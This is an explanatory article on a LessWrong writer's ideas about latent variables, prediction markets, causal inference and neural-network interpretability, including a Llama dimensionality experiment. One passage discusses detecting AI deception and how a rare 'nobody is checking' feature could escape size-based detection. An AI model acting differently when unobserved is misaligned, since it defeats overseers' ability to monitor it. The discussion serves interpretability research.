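# tailcalled on latent variables, concepts and agency in AI alignment

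## What is a latent variable, and how does tailcalled use one to define a vague concept?

tailcalled is the pseudonym of a writer on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Their posts bring psychometrics, the statistics of psychological measurement, to questions about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Much of this work turns on one statistical tool, the latent variable.

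A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly, but that people infer from several things they can observe and use to explain them. Intelligence is the textbook case. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this pattern by a general ability that affects all the scores. Statisticians call the observed variables indicators, since each is an imperfect sign of the latent one. tailcalled uses ageing as an example in a question they posted on Manifold, a site where users bet mostly play money on future events. Grey hair and muscle weakness are both signs of ageing, but there is no "directly observable Essence Of Aging".

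An assumption called conditional independence links the indicators to the latent variable. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of the two gives no further information about the other. For example, grey hair predicts muscle weakness across a whole population because older people have more of both, but it should not predict weakness among people who have aged to exactly the same degree. A university course page, *Conceptual definitions of latent variables*, says that the usual models rule out leftover covariation between indicators once the latent variable is accounted for, causal effects of one indicator on another, and effects of the indicators on the latent variable.

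In symbols, with indicators x₁ to xₙ and a latent variable y, the assumption lets one write

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ P(y) ∏ P(xᵢ | y) dy

The left side is the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every possible combination of indicator values. On the right, P(y) is the probability of each value of the latent variable, and P(xᵢ | y) is the probability that indicator i takes its value if the latent variable equals y. The ∏ multiplies the indicators' probabilities together, which is valid only if the indicators are conditionally independent given y. Since y is unknown, the integral averages this product over every possible value of y, weighted by P(y).

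tailcalled's guide *Latent variables for prediction markets* (2023) describes using a latent variable as "pretending" that there is an extra variable. This can greatly reduce the number of parameters needed. A full joint distribution over n yes-or-no indicators has 2ⁿ − 1 free parameters, so each new indicator roughly doubles the total. In the factorised version, each new indicator adds a fixed number of parameters.

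### Four kinds of model

The guide lists four standard models, which differ in whether the latent variable and the indicators come in degrees or in separate categories.

| | Discrete indicators | Continuous indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous latent variable | Item response theory | Factor analysis |
| Discrete latent variable | Latent class analysis | Mixture model |

When item response theory is applied to exams, the latent variable is a student's ability, and each question is an indicator, answered right or wrong. The chance of a right answer rises with ability along an S-shaped curve. tailcalled programmed a version in which the latent variable y has a bell-shaped distribution and each indicator has a slope a and an offset b. The chance of a yes is 1/(1 + e^−(ay + b)). The offset determines how easily the indicator comes out yes, and the slope determines how closely it follows y.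 One can convert the slope into a loading, the strength of the relation between y and the indicator. Factor analysis applies the same idea to continuous measurements, usually with straight lines instead of S-curves.

A discrete latent variable replaces the scale with a short list of classes. The integral becomes a sum over the classes, and each class has its own probability for each indicator. A mixture model does this for continuous measurements, as when a biologist sees two humps in a distribution of body sizes and infers two species. A forecaster using a continuous latent variable says where on a range the truth probably lies, for instance between "now" and "in 100 years". If the variable is discrete, the forecaster instead lists scenarios, such as a sudden runaway improvement in AI, a slow one, or none at all, and gives each a probability.

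tailcalled thought scenarios more intuitive, but in the guide they preferred the continuous kind. It needs fewer parameters, it suits phenomena that really do come in degrees, and it avoids an awkward question about who writes the list. If the creator of a market on the war in Ukraine offers only "Ukraine wins" and "Russia wins", a forecaster who expects a stalemate has to borrow one of those labels for it. Letting everybody add classes makes a mess, and keeping each person's classes private stops the market from pooling what people know. Bollen, reviewing latent variables for psychologists, treats item response theory, factor analysis and latent class analysis side by side and finds differences as well as similarities in how they define the latent variable, so the choice is more than one of convenience.

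### When will AI code as well as people?

Prediction markets show why someone would want to define a concept this way. People bet on a question, and the current price serves as a probability. Paying out requires a resolution criterion that everyone can check, but the checkable question is often narrower than the one people care about.

tailcalled's main example is the question of when AI will code better than people do. They imagine four markets that each try to capture it. In the first, an AI beats the best humans on a particular programming benchmark. In the second it beats them in a programming competition. The third resolves yes when Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist with a widely read blog, writes a post declaring that AI now codes better than a human, and the fourth when some tracker records a 50% fall in the number of human software engineers. All four are reasonable and all four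 could mislead. A benchmark may have shortcuts, a blogger may call it too early, and a count of engineers may lose its meaning if the job changes.

Suppose each market's forecast for its event is uncertain by decades, and the four average dates are five years apart. The events might arrive in a fixed order, five years apart, with uncertainty only about when the sequence begins. Or they might arrive in more or less any order, because the five-year gaps are small compared with the uncertainty in each date. The separate prices would be the same in both cases, but the correlation among the criteria would be close to 100% in the first and close to zero in the second.

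tailcalled reads that correlation as information about the concept itself. If it is high, "AI coding ability" behaves like a single quantity, and a win on a benchmark is a fair warning that practical change is near. If it is low, then "we have poor concepts, bad resolution criteria", or are watching the wrong things. They expected the truth to fall between the two. All four outcomes depend on how hard programming is for AI and on how much money goes into the field, and each also depends on accidents of its own.

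The independence assumption is doubtful for two of the example's criteria, because Aaronson might well write his post in response to an AI winning the competition. The criteria would then be correlated for a reason unrelated to underlying ability, but the model would attribute that correlation to y.

### A worked case

This example uses invented numbers, not tailcalled's. A latent class model has two classes, "AI codes as well as people by the deadline" and "it does not", each with a prior probability of 0.5. Each of the four criteria is met with probability 0.9 in the first class and 0.2 in the second.

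The answer is then yes on three criteria and no on one. In the first class that result has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0729, and in the second 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0064. With equal priors, the probability of the first class is 0.0729 / (0.0729 + 0.0064), or about 0.92. The single no lowers the probability of the first class but doesn't rule it out, which is roughly how a sensible person would treat one odd benchmark. Two yeses and two noes would lower the probability to 0.24, because with these numbers a no is stronger evidence than a yes.

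Before any criterion is checked, each has a 0.55 probability of being met, halfway between 0.9 and 0.2. If the four were independent, the probability that all are met would be 0.55⁴, about 0.09. Under the model it is about 0.33, because the four tend to be met or missed together.

If the two probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5, each criterion still has an overall probability of 0.55, so four ordinary markets would show the same prices as before. But the correlation between any two criteria drops from about 0.49 to about 0.01, and three yeses out of four now raise the probability of the first class only to 0.58. The first class has the same label as before, but the label now hardly refers to anything.

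The two-class model needs nine numbers, one for the prior and two for each of the four criteria, while the full joint distribution needs fifteen. With twenty criteria, the two-class model would need 41 numbers and the full joint distribution would need 1,048,575.

tailcalled advises using at least three indicators, because two leave the latent variable underdetermined. If two indicators are imperfectly correlated, the latent variable could be the first indicator, with the second as a noisy sign of it, or the reverse. Both interpretations would fit the data equally well. The problem of whether the data fit only one latent variable or several is called identification, and more indicators narrow the choice.

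### Scoring a bet on something undefined

People can make two kinds of bet in a latent variable market. Someone who knows the benchmark's weaknesses can bet on P(xᵢ | y), the chance that an AI passes the benchmark given that AI does or does not code as well as people, without having an opinion on when AI will code that well. A researcher who has just thought of a better training method can bet on P(y) and ignore the benchmark. In tailcalled's Manifold question, people would estimate the chance of Russia losing Crimea if it lost the war. A commenter had assumed they would estimate the chance of Russia losing the war if it lost Crimea, and tailcalled corrected this. "Russia loses the war" stays abstract, and its meaning is whatever indicators such as losing Crimea have in common.

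The market pays traders by a logarithmic scoring rule based on how the criteria resolve, so nobody has to rule on whether AI really codes as well as people. Once all the criteria have resolved, a trader who changed the market's parameters receives the logarithm of the probability that the new parameters gave to the actual outcomes, minus the same figure for the old parameters. In the worked example, suppose a trader raises the probability of the first class from 0.5 to 0.8. If three criteria resolve yes and one resolves no, the trade has raised the probability of that exact result from 0.040 to 0.060, and the trader gains about 0.41 points. If all four resolve no, the trader loses about 0.92 points.

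tailcalled holds that this is the point of the whole apparatus. Its value lies in giving "an objective way of scoring manual predictions" about something that has no objective definition. The correlations do the defining, and the title is a convenience for the people betting. Asked in the comments whether such a market would work just as well with no title, tailcalled agreed that it would. They also conceded a consequence: a market whose y means "Ukraine does well" and one whose y means "Russia does well" fit the same outcomes equally well, with every relation reversed. Their remedy is to fix the direction of one indicator by hand.

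### Objections, and a change of model

SG, a commenter who apparently worked on Manifold, expressed "extreme skepticism". SG argued that a war depends on too many factors for a simple model, and that a latent variable would probably make prices no more accurate than a few plain markets would, such as one on whether China will invade Taiwan by 2030 and another on whether China will invade if it has a recession first. SG expected most of the predictive power to come from people betting directly on the latent variable, with the indicators contributing little.

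tailcalled granted a good part of this. If the aim is to compute y automatically from the indicators, they wrote, conditional markets seem better. But people would still supply the forecasts of y by their own judgement, and the indicators are there to score them. The reply works where y has no agreed criterion, and SG's example looks at first as if it had one. The guide gives a reason to doubt that. A market conditional on China *declaring* war could miss a real war, since Putin invaded Ukraine without declaring one. SG's practical complaints are harder to dismiss. tailcalled knew of no neat way for traders to sell a position before the end, and admitted that their demonstration interface had confused people.

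Another commenter, aa m sa, asked how anyone could bet against the model itself. They pointed out that the choice of latent structure is often the most disputed step in published research, and suggested collecting ordinary forecasts on each indicator and trying several structures on them afterwards. tailcalled doubted that ordinary prices would work, because cautious bettors do not move a price all the way to what they believe. But tailcalled accepted that the original design was flawed because a bet on one indicator alone also changed the latent model. They now preferred to keep the indicator prices separate from the latent model's numbers and let automated traders profit from closing any gap between them.

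Replying to SG, tailcalled also considered switching from item response theory to latent classes, because a list of possible outcomes is easier to understand and to build an interface for. They confirmed the switch in a later review of their own guide for LessWrong's retrospective on 2023 posts, whose results came out in February 2025. By then they were also "somewhat less excited" about the whole proposal. They had come to doubt the value of collecting predictions as an end in itself, and wanted methods for tracing outcomes to root causes. This change was related to their doubts about whether statistical factors track real causes at all.

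### What the platforms built

tailcalled had offered free guidance, code and up to $10,000 to get the idea adopted, and opened betting questions on whether Manifold and Metaculus, a large forecasting site, would build it in by 2025. Traders at one point gave Manifold a 13% chance. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a third-party listing, has both questions as resolved, with last prices of 1% for Manifold and 3% for Metaculus, so the answer was almost certainly no in each case.

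The closest thing to appear since is Metaculus' Indexes feature. An index addresses a vague question, such as how ready the world will be for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2030, by combining forecasts on several concrete questions into one number between −100 and 100. Participants at a November 2024 workshop chose the eight questions for the *AGI Readiness Index*, and Metaculus has since listed two more indexes, on the spread of AI and on threats to US democracy. Metaculus credits other forecasting groups for the inspiration and does not mention tailcalled.

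The resemblance is mostly superficial. Whoever creates an index sets the weights by hand, and Metaculus allows that they may be entirely "vibes-based". The workshop also looked for questions that were as independent as possible, so that each would add something new. In tailcalled's scheme, independence among the indicators would be a sign that the concept had failed. An index has no such test, because it is a weighted average and could be calculated just as easily from eight unrelated questions.

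## When does a statistical factor correspond to something real?

Extra indicators help to pin down a single latent variable, but they don't remove another ambiguity that arises with two or more factors. This ambiguity came up in one of tailcalled's short notes on LessWrong, about the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. tailcalled had proposed an axis made by subtracting conscientiousness from openness, and a commenter objected that the Big Five treats them as two separate dimensions.

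tailcalled answered that the five traits come out of a two-step procedure. Researchers extract the five main dimensions of variation from a large set of words describing people, then rotate those dimensions until they line up with the words. Unless lining up with everyday words counts as a natural criterion, tailcalled argued, any linear combination of the traits is as valid as the traits themselves.

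An invented example shows why. Two uncorrelated factors, F and G, lie behind four questionnaire items. Items 1 and 2 have loadings of 0.8 on F and 0 on G, while items 3 and 4 have loadings of 0 on F and 0.8 on G. Multiplying two items' loadings on each factor and adding the products gives their correlation, which is 0.64 within each pair and 0 between the pairs. Replacing F and G with their sum and difference, each divided by √2 to keep its variance at one, rotates the axes by 45 degrees.

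| | F | G | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Items 3 and 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |

Each squared loading in the new columns is 0.32. Items 1 and 2 therefore correlate at 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64, and items 1 and 3 at 0.32 − 0.32 = 0, as before. If the factors follow a bell curve, the correlations contain all the information about how the items are related, so both versions would fit the data equally well even with a million more respondents.

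Most researchers would pick F and G because each item then depends on only one factor. That makes the result easier to read, but it is weak evidence about what produces the answers. An experiment would give better evidence. A treatment that shifts items 1 and 2 but not items 3 and 4 suggests that something like F exists separately, while one that raises all four together suggests that the sum corresponds to something real. The ambiguity also shrinks if F and G are independent and strongly skewed, because their sum and difference would then be uncorrelated but still dependent on each other, and enough data could reveal this dependence. This matters for tailcalled's later work, which assumes that the important causes in the world are very skewed.

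### Symptoms that cause each other

A factor can also fit well when no common cause exists. In a network model, the observed variables are correlated because they affect one another. tailcalled's example is mental health, where problems such as poor sleep and anxiety tend to occur together. A factor model suggests a broad underlying disorder, but clinicians often try to stabilise one symptom directly, such as sleep, which would be odd if such a disorder were the real problem.

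Suppose that worry causes poor sleep and poor sleep causes fatigue, with a correlation of 0.8 at each step. Worry and fatigue then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A single factor with loadings of 0.8 on worry, 1 on poor sleep and 0.8 on fatigue reproduces all three correlations exactly. But relieving worry would reduce fatigue if the causal chain is right, and would do nothing for it if worry is only a sign of the factor. Three indicators, the number tailcalled recommended for prediction markets, are enough to determine the loadings here, but not the direction of causation.

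tailcalled does not conclude that networks should replace factors. Nobody could stop global warming by freezing a lot of ice and shipping it to warm places, because the cause lies upstream of all the melting. They propose combining the models: reality is a network, and a few variables in it have similar effects on many outcomes. Those variables are the general factors, and they earn the name by what they do in the network.

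### A few very large causes

In August 2024 tailcalled turned to a different complaint in *Linear Diffusion of Sparse Lognormals* (LDSL), a sequence of posts subtitled "Causal Inference Against Scientism". tailcalled published one post a day from 7 to 13 August, then paused when the backlog ran out.

tailcalled, in *[LDSL#0] Some epistemological conundrums*, opens the sequence by asking why people demand an explanation for one outlier when a model already fits the general pattern, why they want "the" cause of something that has many, and why so many regard factor analysis as superficial. tailcalled holds that the factors usually do turn out to be causal, and so rejects the common answer to the last question, that factors are mere aggregates. Their concern is that a factor may be minor even if it is a real cause of many things.

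LDSL is meant to explain how that happens. A lognormal quantity is one whose logarithm follows a bell curve, and such quantities tend to arise when many influences multiply. Ten influences that each double or halve an outcome can leave it anywhere between about a thousandth and a thousand times its starting value. tailcalled's example is a business, which fails if it lacks either a skilled entrepreneur or a market opportunity. "Sparse" means that only a few of these products become large enough to matter. "Linear diffusion" means that the large things affect their surroundings roughly in proportion to their size, and that their effects add up, as when a fireplace and a cup of tea both warm a cold person.

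An epidemic has all of these parts. Many germs circulate, and most have little effect. Occasionally one becomes better at passing from person to person. An infection's growth depends on the number of infected people multiplied by the number of uninfected people, so a modest increase in how easily it spreads between them can turn a negligible germ into a disaster. The disease then causes sickness, deaths and lost work in proportion to the number infected. In tailcalled's account, these later effects cannot make the infection spread further.

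That last step is oversimplified, because sick people who stay at home infect fewer others, so one of the downstream effects also changes the spread. tailcalled allows that diffusion sometimes crosses into a new multiplicative process and then stops or explodes, but gives no rule for predicting when this will happen. They nevertheless extend the pattern to "everything in life", from companies to physics, which is too broad a claim to base on one example described in words. tailcalled is more careful in the opening post, warning that some of the explanations may be "basically just hallucinatory".

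### Why efficient statistics can miss them

The strongest part of the sequence is its argument about what statistical methods detect. In tailcalled's example, an engineer monitors server load. Most of the variation is ordinary, but occasionally a bug in an update changes the load drastically. These outliers make short-run averages unstable. To get stable estimates from limited data, tailcalled says, the engineer should care about relative errors, which in practice means working with logarithms. By that measure, predicting 10 when the truth is 20 is worse than predicting 110 when it is 120.

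Now take a subgroup of N cases that each differ by β from a normal level X. tailcalled treats the group's importance as βN, the total difference it makes. The strength of the statistical signal is roughly

log(1 + β/X) × √N / σ

where σ is the spread of the measurement error on the logarithmic scale. The size of the difference enters only through its logarithm, while the number of cases enters through a square root, which grows much faster.

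If X and σ are both 1, ten thousand cases that each lie 1 above normal have an importance of 10,000 and a signal of about 69. A single case that lies 100,000 above normal is ten times as important, but its signal is only about 11.5. Someone who works through findings in order of statistical strength will reach the small, common effect first.

Whether this does harm depends on how many subgroups there are and how noisy the data is. A signal of 11.5 is still very clear, and an analyst who found both groups could rank them correctly by multiplying each group's difference by its number of members. tailcalled accepts that a single subgroup poses no great problem. But with hundreds of thousands of them, an analyst may go through many trivial findings before reaching one that matters, and enough noise can hide the rare case. tailcalled thinks Bayesian methods, which update prior probabilities on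 evidence, have much the same weakness as classical statistics, unless their users are willing to pursue small chances of something enormous.

Instead, tailcalled recommends root cause analysis, which means breaking an outcome into the contributions that add up to it and looking for the largest. One can do this by checking the most extreme things in the system or by tracing causes backwards from the outcome. This requires what tailcalled calls accounting data, which are complete records in units that can be added. A random sample usually won't do, because it will probably miss the one item that explains most of the total.

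Logarithmic scales work badly for this kind of accounting. tailcalled makes this point using prices. As an invented example, suppose a household's rent rises from 1,000 to 1,200 while twenty small goods fall from 5 to 4.50 each. The household's total bill rises by 17%, but the average of the logarithmic changes corresponds to a fall of about 9%, because it gives rent the same weight as each small good.

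Psychological factors have the same problem. tailcalled argues that rating methods such as item response theory, or the Elo system in chess, produce roughly logarithmic scales. A gap of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one anywhere on the scale. Human perception is often logarithmic too, so people filling in a questionnaire may compress large differences before any analysis begins. A factor score can then rank people well without showing how much of the underlying quantity each person has.

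Root cause analysis requires comparing unlike things, and tailcalled concedes that nobody can say whether an apple is more than an orange. They rely instead on differences of many orders of magnitude, as between a tank and a speck of dust, and on the principle that larger things generally produce smaller ones. They later called it an open question why the large causes should be comparable with one another at all. Their best answer was that these causes all ultimately draw on energy from the sun, but that would do little to help someone decide whether a scandal or a policy better explains an election result.

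The theory is also protected from counterexamples, because when a root cause analysis finds many causes, tailcalled takes this as evidence that somebody framed the question badly. But some outcomes may really have thousands of small causes. tailcalled notes that genome-wide studies, which search for genetic variants associated with a trait, keep finding more variants and explaining more of the variation between people. Where small effects make up most of that variation, a search for one large cause will fail however well the question is framed.

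### Outcomes with several unrelated causes

In a comment thread on genetics, tailcalled gave another reason why a real cause might not show up. Divorce or depression could each have several unrelated causes. If many influences multiply together to produce each of those causes, taking the logarithm of the outcome before looking for them seems natural, but it can make one cause obscure another.

Let the outcome be A + B. For somebody whose A is 1, doubling B from 1 to 2 raises the outcome from 2 to 3, and its logarithm by 0.41. For somebody whose A is 100, the same doubling raises the outcome from 101 to 102, and its logarithm by only 0.01. If one person in a hundred has an A of 1 and everyone else has an A of 100, doubling B raises the logarithm by about 0.014 on average. B would hardly seem to matter in a model fitted to the whole population, even though doubling it raises the outcome by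 half for one person in a hundred.

The other participant in the thread objected that if B has a genetic basis, there must be pairs of people who differ only in the genes for B, and a large enough study would detect the effect of those genes. tailcalled replied that this works only for pairs in whom A is low. Where A is high, two people with very different B genes look almost the same. The argument concerns narrow-sense heritability, roughly the part of the variation predictable by adding up separate genetic effects. Broad-sense heritability, which covers every difference that genotype makes, is unchanged. tailcalled linked the gap between the two to the "missing heritability" that has long puzzled geneticists.

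tailcalled also limits the claim. It does not apply when the outcome is a plain sum of genetic effects, it applies only weakly to the models researchers usually fit to yes-or-no diagnoses, and tailcalled meant it more for personality and social outcomes than for disease. Without the logarithm, doubling B adds exactly 1 for everybody, and the only obstacle is noise from the variation in A. The argument therefore depends on how the causes combine and on the scale the analyst chooses, and a researcher has to establish both for each outcome. If both are as tailcalled supposes, a single factor named "depression" would mostly reflect the most common way people become depressed, and would provide little information about a patient who became depressed in another way.

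### The demand for one good example

After the seven posts, a critic argued at length with tailcalled under one of tailcalled's short notes. The critic had admired tailcalled's earlier research but was not persuaded by the sequence, and asked for a case in which LDSL modelled something that existing theories could not. tailcalled replied that examples would not help, because somebody can build a special theory for any single narrow phenomenon, and that the general theory was mainly useful for deciding which phenomena deserve a narrow theory. The critic asked tailcalled to name some of those phenomena, but tailcalled declined, saying that this would distract from the point.

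tailcalled then said the critic was dismissing them for being anti-reductionist, which the critic denied, and invited the critic to supply a puzzle instead. The critic offered two about neural networks, but tailcalled called one too vague and said the other didn't require LDSL. Finally, the critic went through the sequence post by post. They found that it gave reasonable statistical advice but never compared a model with data, and never returned to several of the opening puzzles, such as what autism is. They considered the epidemic only a motivating example, because tailcalled had never compared it with the models epidemiologists use.

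tailcalled answered that epidemiologists fit one disease at a time, while LDSL concerns all germs at once, so that "there is basically no competition". The central aim of the theory, they wrote, was to explain why "it's generally not relevant to fit quantitative models to data". The exchange ended in insults, though tailcalled did allow that they might be overestimating how broadly LDSL applies.

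The reply answers part of the objection. A theory about which of a million germs will matter does not compete with a model of influenza, so it would be unfair to reject it for predicting influenza less well. But people can be better or worse at choosing what to study, and a test could measure whether the theory helps. One could take a hundred server failures whose causes engineers have since established, give one team the usual statistical tools and another team complete accounts of where the time and memory went, and see which finds the causes sooner. If tailcalled is right, the second team should find them much sooner. This test would not require LDSL to fit a curve, so the claim that fitting is beside the point is no reason to skip it.

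A simulation would take even less work. A commenter on the post of 10 August had asked for one, in the form of a worked toy example in which the traditional analysis goes wrong and tailcalled's does not. tailcalled replied that they had considered it, but that a complete simulation would be long and a simple one might look arbitrary. They asked which the commenter would prefer, but none of the three posts that followed contains either. The critic concluded that the sequence offers, at most, reasons to use certain statistical tools in certain circumstances, and the arithmetic on subgroups and on A + B supports about that much.

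## Do the variables inside an AI system match human concepts?

One of the puzzles the critic offered tailcalled was how to interpret the inner workings of neural networks, and tailcalled gave their own ideas about this in several short notes. In one note, they start from the idea that an agent has to perceive the world, which requires learning features, or summaries of raw sense data that help with prediction. Engineers use deep neural networks to learn features from images because no weighted sum of pixels makes a good cat detector, even though a weighted sum of test answers makes a good intelligence score. tailcalled wondered why weighted sums fail for images, since many causal relationships look roughly linear, especially after taking logarithms.

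tailcalled's first answer was that a perceiver often has to work out which of several processes produced the data. They gave vision as an example, since people see only the light that bounces off an object. Suppose two machines both produce readings that average zero, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 3. A reading between about −1.57 and 1.57 more likely came from the first machine, and a reading outside that range more likely came from the second. Telling them apart this way takes two cut-offs, and a linear rule has only one. One would be enough if the machines had the same spread and different averages.

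tailcalled also made other suggestions about nonlinearity. Two effects that each run in one direction can combine into one that changes direction. For example, a planet can be too close to its star for liquid water, or too far away. Most small-scale nonlinearity disappears into noise, but conservation laws preserve some of it. Nonlinear systems can also settle into one of several stable states and so store information that a linear system would lose. tailcalled guessed that most of the universe is close to linear because it is either empty space or stars, and that people notice the exceptions because they live on a thin boundary between the two.

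The first answer best explains the contrast with intelligence tests. On a test, a correct response is evidence of higher ability whatever the other responses are, because the designers chose questions for which this holds. In an image, a bright pixel may be evidence for or against a cat, depending on the pixels around it.

Many tools for finding human concepts inside a network assume that each concept corresponds to a straight direction. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, found a model that represents a car's position along a curve. The model predicts images of a car on a hill, and its internal vectors formed a string in which neighbouring points corresponded to neighbouring positions of the car. When the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the string and moved the model's internal state along it, the car in the predicted images moved smoothly up and down the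 hill.

### Are the important concepts the large ones?

A network that contains concepts people recognise may also contain others that would mislead them. tailcalled wrote that the "primary hope" against deception is that the concepts people care about have a larger magnitude inside the network than deceptive ones. They compared this to ridge regression, a method of prediction that penalises large coefficients. Ridge regression in effect splits the data into uncorrelated directions and multiplies the ordinary coefficient for each one by

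λ / (λ + α)

where λ is the variance of the data along that direction and α is the strength of the penalty. If α is 1, a direction with variance 10 keeps 91% of its coefficient, while a direction with variance 0.1 keeps 9%. A prediction made this way relies on the large directions and nearly ignores the small ones.

The hope relies on size separating the two kinds of concept, but a feature's variance depends on how often it is active as well as how strongly. To use invented numbers, a feature active half the time at strength 6.3 has a variance of about 10, while one active once in a thousand cases at strength 10 has a variance of about 0.1. If the second feature stood for "nobody is checking", ridge regression would almost discard it, even though it is the stronger of the two when active. That might suit someone who wants to read off an ordinary human concept, but it would be a serious problem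 for someone trying to catch deception. In LDSL, tailcalled made much the same complaint about standard statistics, where small, common effects obscure rare, large ones.

A feature's size in a network's representations may also depend on how simple the feature is. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses evidence that networks can represent simple, linear features more strongly than others. This would favor honest concepts if deceptive ones were always more complicated, but many of the concepts people care about are complicated too.

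tailcalled tried to extend the idea from data to a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They proposed removing one direction from the weights and seeing how far the probability of a given output falls. This has a trivial solution, which is to remove the direction that contains all the weights. That "explains" any output, but only by saying that the network's weights caused it. tailcalled therefore needed a way to divide the weights into parts. They considered using second derivatives, but worried that these would mix real mechanisms with nonexistent ones.

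They also distrusted the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each weight changes slightly. Their toy example is a network whose output is a product of weights, like a single path through many layers. The gradient for each weight w is the whole product divided by w, so credit is proportional to 1/w. With weights of 0.5, 2 and 4, the product is 4 and the gradients are 8, 2 and 1, so the smallest weight gets the most credit. tailcalled thought credit should obviously be proportional to w, which would make this the worst possible answer, but allowed that gradients might still help find small improvements to a network.

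The example shows that a gradient is a poor measure of contribution, but tailcalled's alternative is less obvious than they suggest. Setting any one of the three weights to zero makes the product zero, so a removal test would give all three equal credit. Multiplying each gradient by its weight also gives equal credit, since the result is 4 every time.

### An experiment on Llama

tailcalled then tested how concentrated a real model's computations are. They used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's language model. Like other transformers, it has a residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its output. In this model the vector has 4,096 dimensions. tailcalled called each addition a "write", and hoped that most writes would fall within perhaps a hundred dimensions, which would make the network far easier to study.

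tailcalled gave the model the opening "I believe the meaning of life is", and it continued with a few repetitive sentences about happiness. They stacked the 2,272 writes involved into a matrix and applied singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how large the writes are along each one. The writes were much larger along two directions than along the rest, but most of the others were still too large to neglect, so there was no natural cutoff for which directions to keep.

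Next, tailcalled restricted every write to the top k directions and measured the probability the clipped model assigned to the original text. The probability was low and erratic with up to about 300 directions. From there to about 1,500, it was steadier but still low, and the writes became enormous. tailcalled inferred that the network has runaway dynamics that some of the discarded directions normally suppress. Between 1,500 and 2,000 directions, the writes shrank and the probability returned to normal. tailcalled then searched for the number of directions this text needed and found it was 1,886.

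The procedure assumed that "bigger = more important", which tailcalled tested by removing one direction at a time. Size and importance were correlated, but with clear exceptions. When the directions were ranked by their individual importance instead of size, the model needed more of them to perform reasonably. Neither ranking is enough, perhaps because a small direction may matter by limiting a large one, as the runaway writes suggest. This is also evidence against relying on size alone to pick out the concepts that matter.

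tailcalled repeated the search with three more texts, and let the clipped model write freely each time.

| Text | Dimensions kept | What the clipped model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of life | 1,886 | Broken sentences about being happy |
| English to French word list | 2,518 | Several correct translations, mixed with repetition and errors |
| Message congratulating a team | 2,696 | A readable message with odd slips |
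| The theory of relativity | 3,329 | Fluent and mostly sensible physics |

tailcalled had hoped to find some dimensions that every task uses and others that belong to particular tasks. Instead, they could predict the overlap between any two texts to within about 1% by assuming that each text used a random selection of dimensions. Two random selections of 1,886 and 2,518 dimensions out of 4,096 would share about 1,886 × 2,518 / 4,096, or 1,159. tailcalled called the result close to the worst case.

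This evidence is weaker than it looks. A set of 2,272 writes can span at most 2,272 dimensions, so the first text needed 83% of the maximum possible. The relativity text must have involved at least 3,329 writes, so part of the difference between the two may be due to length. The selections for the relativity text and the team message are also so large that they must share at least 1,929 dimensions. They would be expected to share 2,191 by chance, so any pattern would be hard to see.

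tailcalled later found a bug as well. Each layer of a transformer writes twice, once from its attention step, which moves information between words, and once from a feed-forward step. The decomposition had included only the attention writes. The count fits this, because the model has 32 layers and 2,272 is exactly 32 writes for each of 71 tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. The experiment shows that a few perpendicular directions could not reproduce these texts. It doesn't show that the model lacks recognisable concepts, because a concept could be spread over many of those directions.

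### When must two learners share a concept?

Work by the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell is more optimistic. Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post arguing against the hypothesis, summarises it as the claim that a wide variety of minds should converge on the same compact summaries of the world. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that one such convergence must happen under certain conditions.

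The proof concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observed things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each learner's latent variable must satisfy mediation, which is the conditional independence that tailcalled's prediction markets also assume. It shows that Alice can be sure her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, only if hers also satisfies redundancy, meaning that anyone could work out its value from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

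Redundancy is sufficient because Bob's latent variable must account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. If X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent variable on their own, Bob's must determine it too. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could choose X₁ itself as his latent variable. This choice is valid because X₁ and X₂ carry no further information about each other once X₁ is known. Alice's latent variable must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, a function of X₂.

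Temperature is the standard example. Any sizeable part of a gas at equilibrium is enough to measure it, and once it is known, the detailed states of two distant parts are nearly independent. The theorem also tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias flipped in two batches of 1,000. The batches almost always have the same majority result, so knowing one result leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

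A variable like "AI codes as well as people" can satisfy mediation and still fail redundancy. In the earlier two-class example, learning how one criterion resolved would still leave about 0.6 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the class. Another forecaster could therefore predict the same results with a latent variable that doesn't translate into this one. But with twenty such criteria in two groups of ten, either group alone would nearly determine the class. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this kind of grouping because it gives much tighter guarantees.

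The guarantee doesn't always apply, because some sets of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the observations are independent once some quantity that all of them reveal is known. "Dog" is a hard case at small scales, because a tiny cube of tissue may not reveal whether it came from a dog or a cat unless it happens to contain DNA. The theorem also shows only that Alice's concept is *some* function of Bob's variables. An AI that predicted strawberries by simulating atoms would contain the information needed to identify one, but people would already need the concept of a strawberry to find it. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, a post making a similar argument, acknowledges that tiny differences between two learners' predictions can sometimes cause large failures of translation. It proposes that the learners run an experiment wherever their predictions differ,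 which would be difficult if they differed only about something very rare.

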